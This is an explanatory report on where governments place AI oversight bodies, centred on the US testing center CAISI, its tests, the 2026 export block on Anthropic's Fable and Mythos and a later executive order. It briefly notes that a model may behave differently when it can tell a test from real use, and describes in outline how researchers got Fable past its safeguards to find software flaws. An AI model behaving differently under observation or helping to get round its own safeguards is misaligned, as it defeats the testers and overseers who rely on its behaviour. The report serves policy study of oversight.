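# Where governments place AI oversight bodies, and how well those bodies can monitor advanced AI

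## What an AI oversight body does and why its department matters

An AI oversight body is a government unit that tests, monitors or regulates advanced AI systems, with or without legal powers. Several governments now have one, in quite different parts of the state. The United States has its testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The United Kingdom has its AI Security Institute in a science ministry, the European Union runs its AI Office as a unit of the European Commission, and China's internet regulator reviews models before release. A body's host department is the ministry, agency or office it belongs to and gets its money and orders through.

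The same team of forty testers, with the same skills, would have different powers and limits depending on where a government placed it. In a commerce ministry, the testers would work for a minister whose main job is to help companies grow. In a security agency, they could read classified reports on foreign hackers but might not be able to tell the public what they found. In the office of a president or prime minister, a worrying result could reach the person who decides within the hour, but the whole team might be gone after the next election. In an independent agency, no minister could order them to soften a finding, but a legislature would have to create the agency first.

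A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes as new models arrive. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The two can differ, because a model that can write working attack code may still refuse nearly every request for it. A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during one run. Pre-deployment access is a government's chance to test a model before release, when a finding can still change the release.

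### Four steps of monitoring

Monitoring a frontier model takes four steps: getting access to it, measuring it, interpreting the measurements, and acting on the result.

Access is a problem because an unreleased model exists only on computers that its developer controls. Where no law compels the developer to grant access, the government has to ask for it. An outright refusal would be easier to spot from outside than partial access, where testers get only a few days, an early version, or a version with its safety filters switched on, so they can't see how the model behaves without them. A model that a company uses only internally may never be tested, because there is no release to prompt a test.

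Measuring a model's abilities takes computing power, good test questions and people who know how to get the best work out of it. A low score can result from a weak model or from poor testing. Rare behavior is also hard to detect. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, and the runs are independent, a hundred test runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it even once. Testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. These figures assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which it may not if it can tell the two apart.

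Someone then has to review those 3,000 runs. If each transcript has 50,000 words and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading them all takes 10,000 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for the forty testers. Someone also has to decide what the results mean, such as whether a good score on questions about laboratory work shows that the model could help a beginner make a pathogen. Computer scientists can't settle that without biologists, and some of the relevant knowledge may be classified.

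Acting on a result can mean privately warning the developer, publishing a report, requesting a fix, or imposing a delay or ban. A delay or ban requires legal power, or influence with someone who has it. Good technical work is most easily wasted at this stage. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

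### What the host department determines

Every department that hosts an oversight body also has other goals, such as promoting an industry or using its products. When those goals clash with the oversight work, the department has a mission conflict. The Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered other homes for CAISI because that mission could conflict with safety. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow explains that oversight tends to lose such conflicts because short-term economic effects are easy to monitor and industry presses for them, while long-term effects on the public are hard to assess. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because of this problem.

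The reporting line determines who can overrule or fire the body's head. It can also undo the body's formal protections. Barkow argues that if an agency that answers to the president can veto the decisions of one meant to be independent, the independent agency's other protections become meaningless.

An oversight body's legal powers come from statutes, but it can sometimes work through its host department's powers. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. CAISI cannot impose such controls, but it sits in the same department as the officials who can, so its test results could inform their decisions if they ask for them first.

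Security clearances matter most for tests that involve weapons or cyberattacks. A security agency already has cleared staff, guarded rooms and separate computer networks. A science ministry has to set up its own or borrow them, and until then its testers may be unable to learn which of a model's answers are dangerous. But vetting is slow and can exclude foreign specialists, and cleared staff can't freely discuss puzzling results with outside researchers.

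An oversight body's freedom to publish often depends on the norms of its host department, since scientists expect to publish their work and intelligence officers don't. But being in a civilian department is little guarantee of that freedom. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI, a civilian body, from publishing its model assessments.

An oversight body also takes on its department's pay and hiring rules. People who can test a frontier model can often earn far more at a company that makes one than on a standard government salary. Officials who hope for such a job may also go easy on a future employer. The usual remedy is to ban officials from certain jobs for a year or two after they leave, but this makes recruitment harder. Barkow suggests higher salaries to make up for it, and points to the American board that oversees company auditors, whose members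 earn more than the securities commissioners above them.

Controlling an oversight body's budget is a less visible way to control the body. Most American agencies send their budget requests through the president's budget office. The Consumer Product Safety Commission may send its request to Congress at the same time, but it still went decades without an increase. Charging fees to the regulated industry can fund an agency without going through the president or Congress, but this worked badly in banking. Two regulators were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, and those institutions could choose between them. In Barkow's account, the regulators competed for business by overriding state consumer protection laws. A fee on AI developers would carry that risk only if developers could choose their regulator.

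Finally, the host department determines which legislative committee writes the laws governing the body and questions its officials. The House Science Committee handled a 2026 bill on CAISI. Moving CAISI to the War Department would bring in the armed services committees, whose members know more about weapons than about technical standards.

### How governments choose

The choice of a host department usually starts from what already exists rather than from a search for the best host. When lawmakers discussed moving CAISI, the Energy Department came up because it has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State and War Departments came up because of their expertise in diplomacy and military use.

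A president can create an office by executive order, or a department head by department order, as soon as the order is drafted, while passing a law can take years. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) compared the results of these methods across 425 American agencies created between 1946 and 1995.

| | Created by law | By executive order | By department order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
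| Number of agencies | 180 | 43 | 172 |
| Located in the president's executive office | 10.1% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Located in a cabinet department | 45.8% | 18.6% | 83.7% |
| Political appointees with fixed terms | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average years the agency lasted | 17.6 | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Agencies created by order are closer to the president, have no fixed terms and don't last as long. The law itself may not explain the whole difference in lifespan, because agencies created by law also tended to be bigger and presumably had more support in Congress from the start. The averages also count years only up to the end of the data, when many agencies were still running. The other 30 agencies came from reorganization plans, which presidents submitted and which took effect unless Congress objected. They lasted 18.6 years on average, slightly longer than those created by law, but most such plans date from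 before 1983, so these agencies had more time to run before the data ended.

An executive order can also lead to a law. Republicans in Congress had dismissed the idea of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer program, before President Kennedy created it by executive order. Howell and Lewis note that by the time Congress moved to give it a basis in law, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and closing it would have meant a fight. The equivalent for an AI oversight body is statutory footing, which CAISI lacks. It means that a law establishes the body and sets its duties, so a minister or president cannot end either alone.

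Rivalry between departments also affects the choice of department and continues afterwards, so the organization chart can be a poor guide to who decides. Commerce formally issued the export controls on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence involving the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders, with the commerce secretary apparently less important.

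Legislators may resist moving an oversight body to another department, because the move usually takes it away from one committee and gives it to another. Some opposed a special House panel on AI for a similar reason. Democrats considered creating the panel as they prepared to take over the House after the midterm elections of November 2026, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

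### The politics of agency design

Political scientists have studied this bargaining for decades, mostly in the United States. Terry Moe gave a bleak account in a 1989 chapter on the politics of bureaucratic structure. Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary written by graduate students, starts his argument with the interest groups that win a new agency. They know they may lose the next election, so they protect the agency with rigid rules that they would never choose on technical grounds. The losers also have to agree to the design, and they ask for appeals, delays and openings for political interference, which make the agency work worse. Presidents then add their own controls. The resulting agency is a compromise between people who want different things, and nobody designed it to be effective.

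Moe's examples were the American agencies for product safety, workplace safety and the environment. If his argument also holds for AI, companies that oppose oversight will often accept a new body but fight over where the government places it and how many steps it must complete before acting.

One part of this bargain is the attempt to keep presidents out. David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) explains when and how politicians create agencies insulated from political control, above all from the president's. A new majority can repeal the law that insulates an agency, and Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, accepts that a law alone is no guarantee. By his count, close to 60% of the agencies created since 1946 had ended. But in his data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the insulated ones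 lasted longer. He argues that Congress closes an agency only when its dislike of the agency's policies outweighs the political difficulty of closing it. An agency that the president can't easily steer tends to stay near what Congress wants, so Congress rarely dislikes its policies that much.

This reasoning depends on new laws being hard to pass, as they are in the United States. In a two-party parliamentary system, as Lewis acknowledges, a new government can usually change the statute, so a British law would protect an AI institute less than an identical American law would.

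Barkow examines capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Shielding an agency from the president does not prevent this. She worries most about fields where rich, organized companies face only the scattered general public, which is a fair description of frontier AI. Lawyers usually define an independent agency as one whose head the president may remove only for good cause, but Barkow thinks this rule protects independence much less than people suppose. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took about twenty months on average to get a majority of their own party onto independent commissions, and commissions with such a majority tend to follow the president's policies.

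She focuses instead on five features that the legal literature had mostly ignored: the source of funding, the rules on who may serve and where they may work afterwards, relations with other federal agencies, relations with the states, and political tools such as the ability to produce information that carries political weight. A body inside a department could have several of these, and an independent one could lack them all. Her evidence comes mainly from consumer protection and banking, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy, though the industry pressure she describes doesn't depend on any particular technology. In a reply, *Agency Hygiene*, Nicholas Bagley (2010) points out that her advice leaves open what to do about an agency that industry has already captured, since Congress may take a very long time to rebuild one.

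### The case for each placement

One argument for placing an oversight body in a commerce or science ministry is that companies will more readily show an unreleased model to a ministry they already work with than to a police force or a spy agency. This matters where no law forces companies to share their models, because testers then need the companies' cooperation. Such ministries also tend to have experience with measurement and technical standards.

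A security agency can test AI models for the worst dangers using classified information, such as how an actual weapon works or which software flaws a foreign government is using. It already has the cleared staff and secure computers for this work. It also knows a good deal about the people who would misuse a model.

AI affects every ministry, and only the president or prime minister can settle disputes between ministries. A unit in the leader's own office can draw staff from any department, start work without waiting for a law, and get a decision on a test result the same day.

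The argument for an independent agency is that its findings are easier to trust, because its officials can report bad news about a company the government favors, or a model the government uses, without needing permission from people who don't want it made public. If its duties and funding are set in law, the agency can also keep its experts through a change of government.

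## The United States testing center in the Commerce Department

CAISI started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's job was to carry out parts of an executive order on AI that President Biden had issued that week. Raimondo explained the choice of NIST by citing its long record of producing science-based definitions and metrics (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*).

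Nobody had settled how to measure the dangers of a frontier model, so NIST, a measurement agency, was a reasonable place to begin. NIST also writes standards with companies and leaves enforcement to others, so a company that shows it an unreleased model isn't showing the model to a regulator. ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, describes NIST as a trusted and impartial leader in technical standards for over a century, but chronically underfunded. The memo asks Congress for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work that year.

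The lack of enforcement was intentional. At a workshop in November 2023, NIST (2023) described the approach as voluntary commitments by companies, combined with government standards and evaluations.

### A new purpose in 2025

In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it in NIST. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would be industry's main government contact for testing. It would still evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and would also compare American AI with foreign rivals and help resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term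 risk toward innovation and speed.

CAISI's priorities fit that reading. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, starting with the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad. Tracking competition with China came third. NIST did not mention testing American models before release in any of the five, although the fourth, secure deployment, could include it.

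The government renamed the center again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's main contact and still includes the voluntary agreements, but replaces "AI" with "SI".

### Testing by agreement

CAISI gets access to models before deployment through voluntary agreements with developers. Financial Express (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the companies it works with. CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had done 40 evaluations so far. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of those three agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports.

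Under an agreement, CAISI's researchers examine an unreleased model for risks and weaknesses. They may also test its safeguards, the filters and training meant to stop it from answering dangerous requests. Lutnick's 2025 statement gives the center the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so it depends on the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for questions that involve classified information.

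The center also has much other work. NIST counts seventeen tasks for it in President Trump's AI Action Plan, from security research to analysis of global competition. CAISI also helps evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. This work is useful, but it makes the center part of the government's effort to adopt the products it tests.

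Foreign models with open weights are easier for CAISI to get. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. CAISI needs no agreement to test such a model, and the developer cannot end the test early.

### The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In one such assessment, published on May 1, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a science test to check that it had set the model up properly.

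CAISI then used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones where the Chinese model did badly. The table gives results on six of the nine for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

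| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
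| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Overall capability score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI gave each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

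so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, and put the abilities on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives it about twelve times the odds on any task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

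CAISI estimated how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones by comparing the best models from each country over time, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only two months old. The estimates differ mostly because they are based on different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the American models on well-known public benchmarks but fell well behind on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose questions are not public and so are harder to train for.

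The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weights the five fields. Each counts equally, however many benchmarks it has. Of the nine benchmarks, cyber and abstract reasoning have one each, so two tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly would make up 40% of the weight, while three mathematics tests on which it did well would share 20%. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from only some of the tasks. Another reasonable weighting could give a shorter lag, though the results on the unpublished questions would still count against DeepSeek's claim of near parity.

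CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

This is careful work, and CAISI published enough of the method for others to dispute it. The work is about competition with China, which is one of the center's stated priorities and a comfortable subject for a commerce ministry. An official deciding whether to allow an American model's release would need other measurements, such as how easily an attacker can get past its safeguards and how much more it would help the attacker than older models do.

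### Money, staff and directors

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to IFP, a think tank. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a Technology Modernization Fund loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September, and in November an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's allocation at $10 million a year. That is about a fifth of the increase ARI had wanted for NIST's AI work in 2025.

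The center's staff is also small, less than a third the size of its British counterpart's, according to Transformer. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, is head of AI safety, and Andrew Kane was chief of staff as of March 2026. Even with excellent people, a center this small can lose much of its knowledge of a subject when one of them leaves, and the Associated Press reports that it has had departures.

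CAISI had three heads in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, and the White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says the removal came after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in conflict with the company, which the War Department had labeled a supply chain risk in February.

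Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over within about a week. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He still held both jobs in November. CAISI therefore spent its most eventful months under a new director, and then under one who was also running a standards agency.

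### The block on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a method that bypassed them across many kinds of cyberattack.

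Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On the evening of June 12, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the rule covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

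The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a separate part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls that Lutnick used. His order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop particular customers in China from buying chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

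*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

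Commerce stretched both grounds. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from the model's weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the code. Fable's users never receive the model, which stays on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't clearly have that power now. Although the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

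The controls lasted eighteen days. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their tests. All of this would have been useful to CAISI before June,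 but the center could only ask for it.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The administration stopped GPT-5.6 from reaching the general public without issuing an order. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed but said it didn't want this to become the normal way to release models.

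CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official disputed this, saying companies need no permission and all testing is voluntary. The official cited Trump's executive order of June 2, which rules out mandatory federal licensing of models.

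The official was right that no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models off the market. In *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), Altman describes weeks of discussion with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that led to changes, but doesn't say what they were. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, openly acknowledged the pressure in July, when he told a House committee that companies now know BIS can limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

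### How much CAISI's tests counted

Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on either decision. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the shutdown, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after Lutnick's Friday letter. Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who gave input on the administration's first response to Mythos. The list includes the White House staff secretary and a presidential policy assistant, but nobody from CAISI.

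Kessler, however, told Congress that the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. If so, CAISI's tests were the technical basis for the block. But Kessler had an obvious interest in presenting the order as a technical judgment, and in the report of his testimony he doesn't describe any CAISI finding that Fable was too dangerous to stay on the market.

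Anthropic's account makes such a finding less likely. The company says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is an interested party too, and CAISI has not published its results. If the claim is accurate, the center's experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter, so he either acted before hearing their view or wasn't persuaded by it.

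A simple comparison with other models could have informed the decision. Anthropic later gave the tasks from the Amazon report to other models and found that several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. This suggests that the reported incident gave attackers little they didn't already have, though it doesn't show that Fable was safe, since a bypass that works on minor flaws might also work on serious ones. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that it can run several models on the same tasks, and testing a handful of vulnerabilities would have been a much smaller job.

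CAISI probably mattered more for GPT-5.6, because it did its additional testing before the wider release. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows what CAISI found, or whether a worse result would have delayed the release further.

### The growth mission and the missing statute

One explanation for CAISI's weakness is that its testing conflicts with Commerce's mission to promote economic growth. The changes of 2025 fit this explanation well. Lutnick's statement and the focus areas of March 2026 both put innovation and adoption ahead of finding dangers in American models.

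In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two of the most advanced American AI products off the market over one reported bypass, which a department captured by its growth mission would be unlikely to do. Pressure to reopen access came from outside the department. According to Transformer, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed Commerce to work with Anthropic on bringing the models back, while a White House economic official pressed for terms friendlier to industry. The White House was also behind Burns's removal.

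CAISI also stayed in the same department throughout. The Commerce Department had the same mission of economic growth when Raimondo created the institute to work on safety. Less than two years later, a new secretary changed its name and purpose. He didn't need a vote in Congress because no statute establishes CAISI. Congress has given NIST duties on AI, including in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which NIST says directs it to support AI research and set up testbeds. But those duties apply to NIST as a whole and don't require it to keep a center that tests frontier models.

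A law establishing CAISI would therefore have made the changes of 2025 harder. It could also have protected Burns by setting a fixed term and limiting the grounds for dismissal. But it would not necessarily have changed the decision on Fable. Lutnick's power came from export law, and Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter doesn't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary export licenses. If those departments had no right to be consulted, a permanent CAISI wouldn't have had one either, unless Congress had also required the secretary to obtain its assessment before restricting a model.

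The missing statute is still the better explanation for the center's instability. The growth mission influenced which work CAISI put first, but the lack of legal protection let political leaders change its purpose and its director at will. There was also no founding law to prevent changes to its reporting line. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November 2026, CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

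## American testing under the NSA, the Treasury and the White House

The White House began moving AI testing out of the Commerce Department well before November. On June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the job of deciding which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to need special handling. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, got only a right to be consulted.

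The order's central agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the War Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA shares the work with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a Homeland Security agency that helps defend civilian government networks and services such as power and water.

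### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave these agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model whose abilities pass a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The table shows who does what, including a related task from section 2.

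| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the classified benchmarks and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the commerce secretary through NIST |
| Make the final determination on covered frontier models | NSA director | National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director, others in the War Department |
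| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |

The Commerce Department has a voice on the benchmarks but is missing from the list for the determination itself. The order never mentions CAISI.

The sentence giving the NSA director the final say is ambiguous. It follows a clause about setting the threshold, so "such a determination" could mean the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the arrangement a significant choice because it gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI. That holds under any reading, since whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models pass it.

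Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which may be well before they release it to the public. They can also choose those partners together with the government. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework's terms as the order describes them.

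Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, compares part of this plan to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of companies that run critical infrastructure. Those companies reportedly used it to find thousands of software flaws, which the software's makers could then fix before anyone published them. The order's clearinghouse would coordinate such work across government and industry.

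Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. The clause only stops officials from using section 3 as their legal basis for requiring a license, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws. Lutnick could therefore, without breaching the order, use export law to require licenses for foreign nationals to use Fable and Mythos.

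Section 5 also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a model too long or showed it to the wrong people, the developer would have to sue under a contract or some other law. The order provides no new money, so the agencies must carry it out with funds Congress has already given them.

### The version Trump refused to sign

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on May 21. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, campaigned against the draft overnight. Trump canceled the event, saying he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

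The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the partner release, down from 90 in the draft. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 matters a lot if people are to read what a model did in its tests. Forty full-time testers have about 20,600 hours in 90 days and 6,900 in 30. Reading 3,000 transcripts would take 10,000 hours, so the testers could read them all twice in 90 days. In 30 days they could read only about two-thirds of them, and would have no time left to run the tests.

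BGR also notes that the May draft sent the other departments directly to NIST's director, while the signed order has them consult the commerce secretary, with NIST's director acting for him. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shorter access period the only substantive change, and the new route may just be a matter of protocol. But it puts Lutnick, a political appointee, between NIST's scientists and the people building the benchmarks, and he had already changed the center's purpose once.

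Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had delayed the order but barely changed it before Trump signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans.

### The publication halt and the hidden framework

About a week after the signing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

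The same people said the announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared in May because White House officials told the center to take it down while they finished the order. The sources described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Bessent, who had both pushed for security to play a bigger part in model evaluation. Some other officials were upset because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

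OpenAI defended CAISI and asked the government to give it more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the center's testing. Developers may have had reason to prefer CAISI because it couldn't block a release, whereas AI analysts told the Journal that companies might worry about security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. OpenAI's support is some evidence that CAISI is competent, and perhaps also that companies didn't find it burdensome.

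The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order. On August 3, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CAISI still did not resume publishing. That month, members of Congress began to ask why, and in November the Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the center as still silent.

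As of September, the administration had also not released the framework or indicated when it might, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

The order doesn't require this much secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, which presumably covers matters such as how a company applies, how long officials keep a model and what they may do with it. The White House could publish those terms without revealing any test questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked it to do so.

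In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". This is one of the few public signs that the framework is operating, and it comes from the head of the company under review. CBS reported his remarks but didn't say whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long the testers had it, or whether they asked for changes.

### CAISI's officials and the White House

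Two news reports give different accounts of CAISI's staff moving closer to the president. On October 12, Reuters, in an item published by Channel NewsAsia, relayed a report from the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Associated Press report of November 8 mentions no transfer, only the request to report informally to an unnamed White House office.

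The Information relied on a White House official, who cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. The Associated Press relied on former officials, who stayed anonymous to avoid repercussions for current staff. The accounts may describe separate steps, or a single planned transfer that had become a looser arrangement by November. The White House confirmed neither account. Reuters couldn't immediately reach it, and it didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

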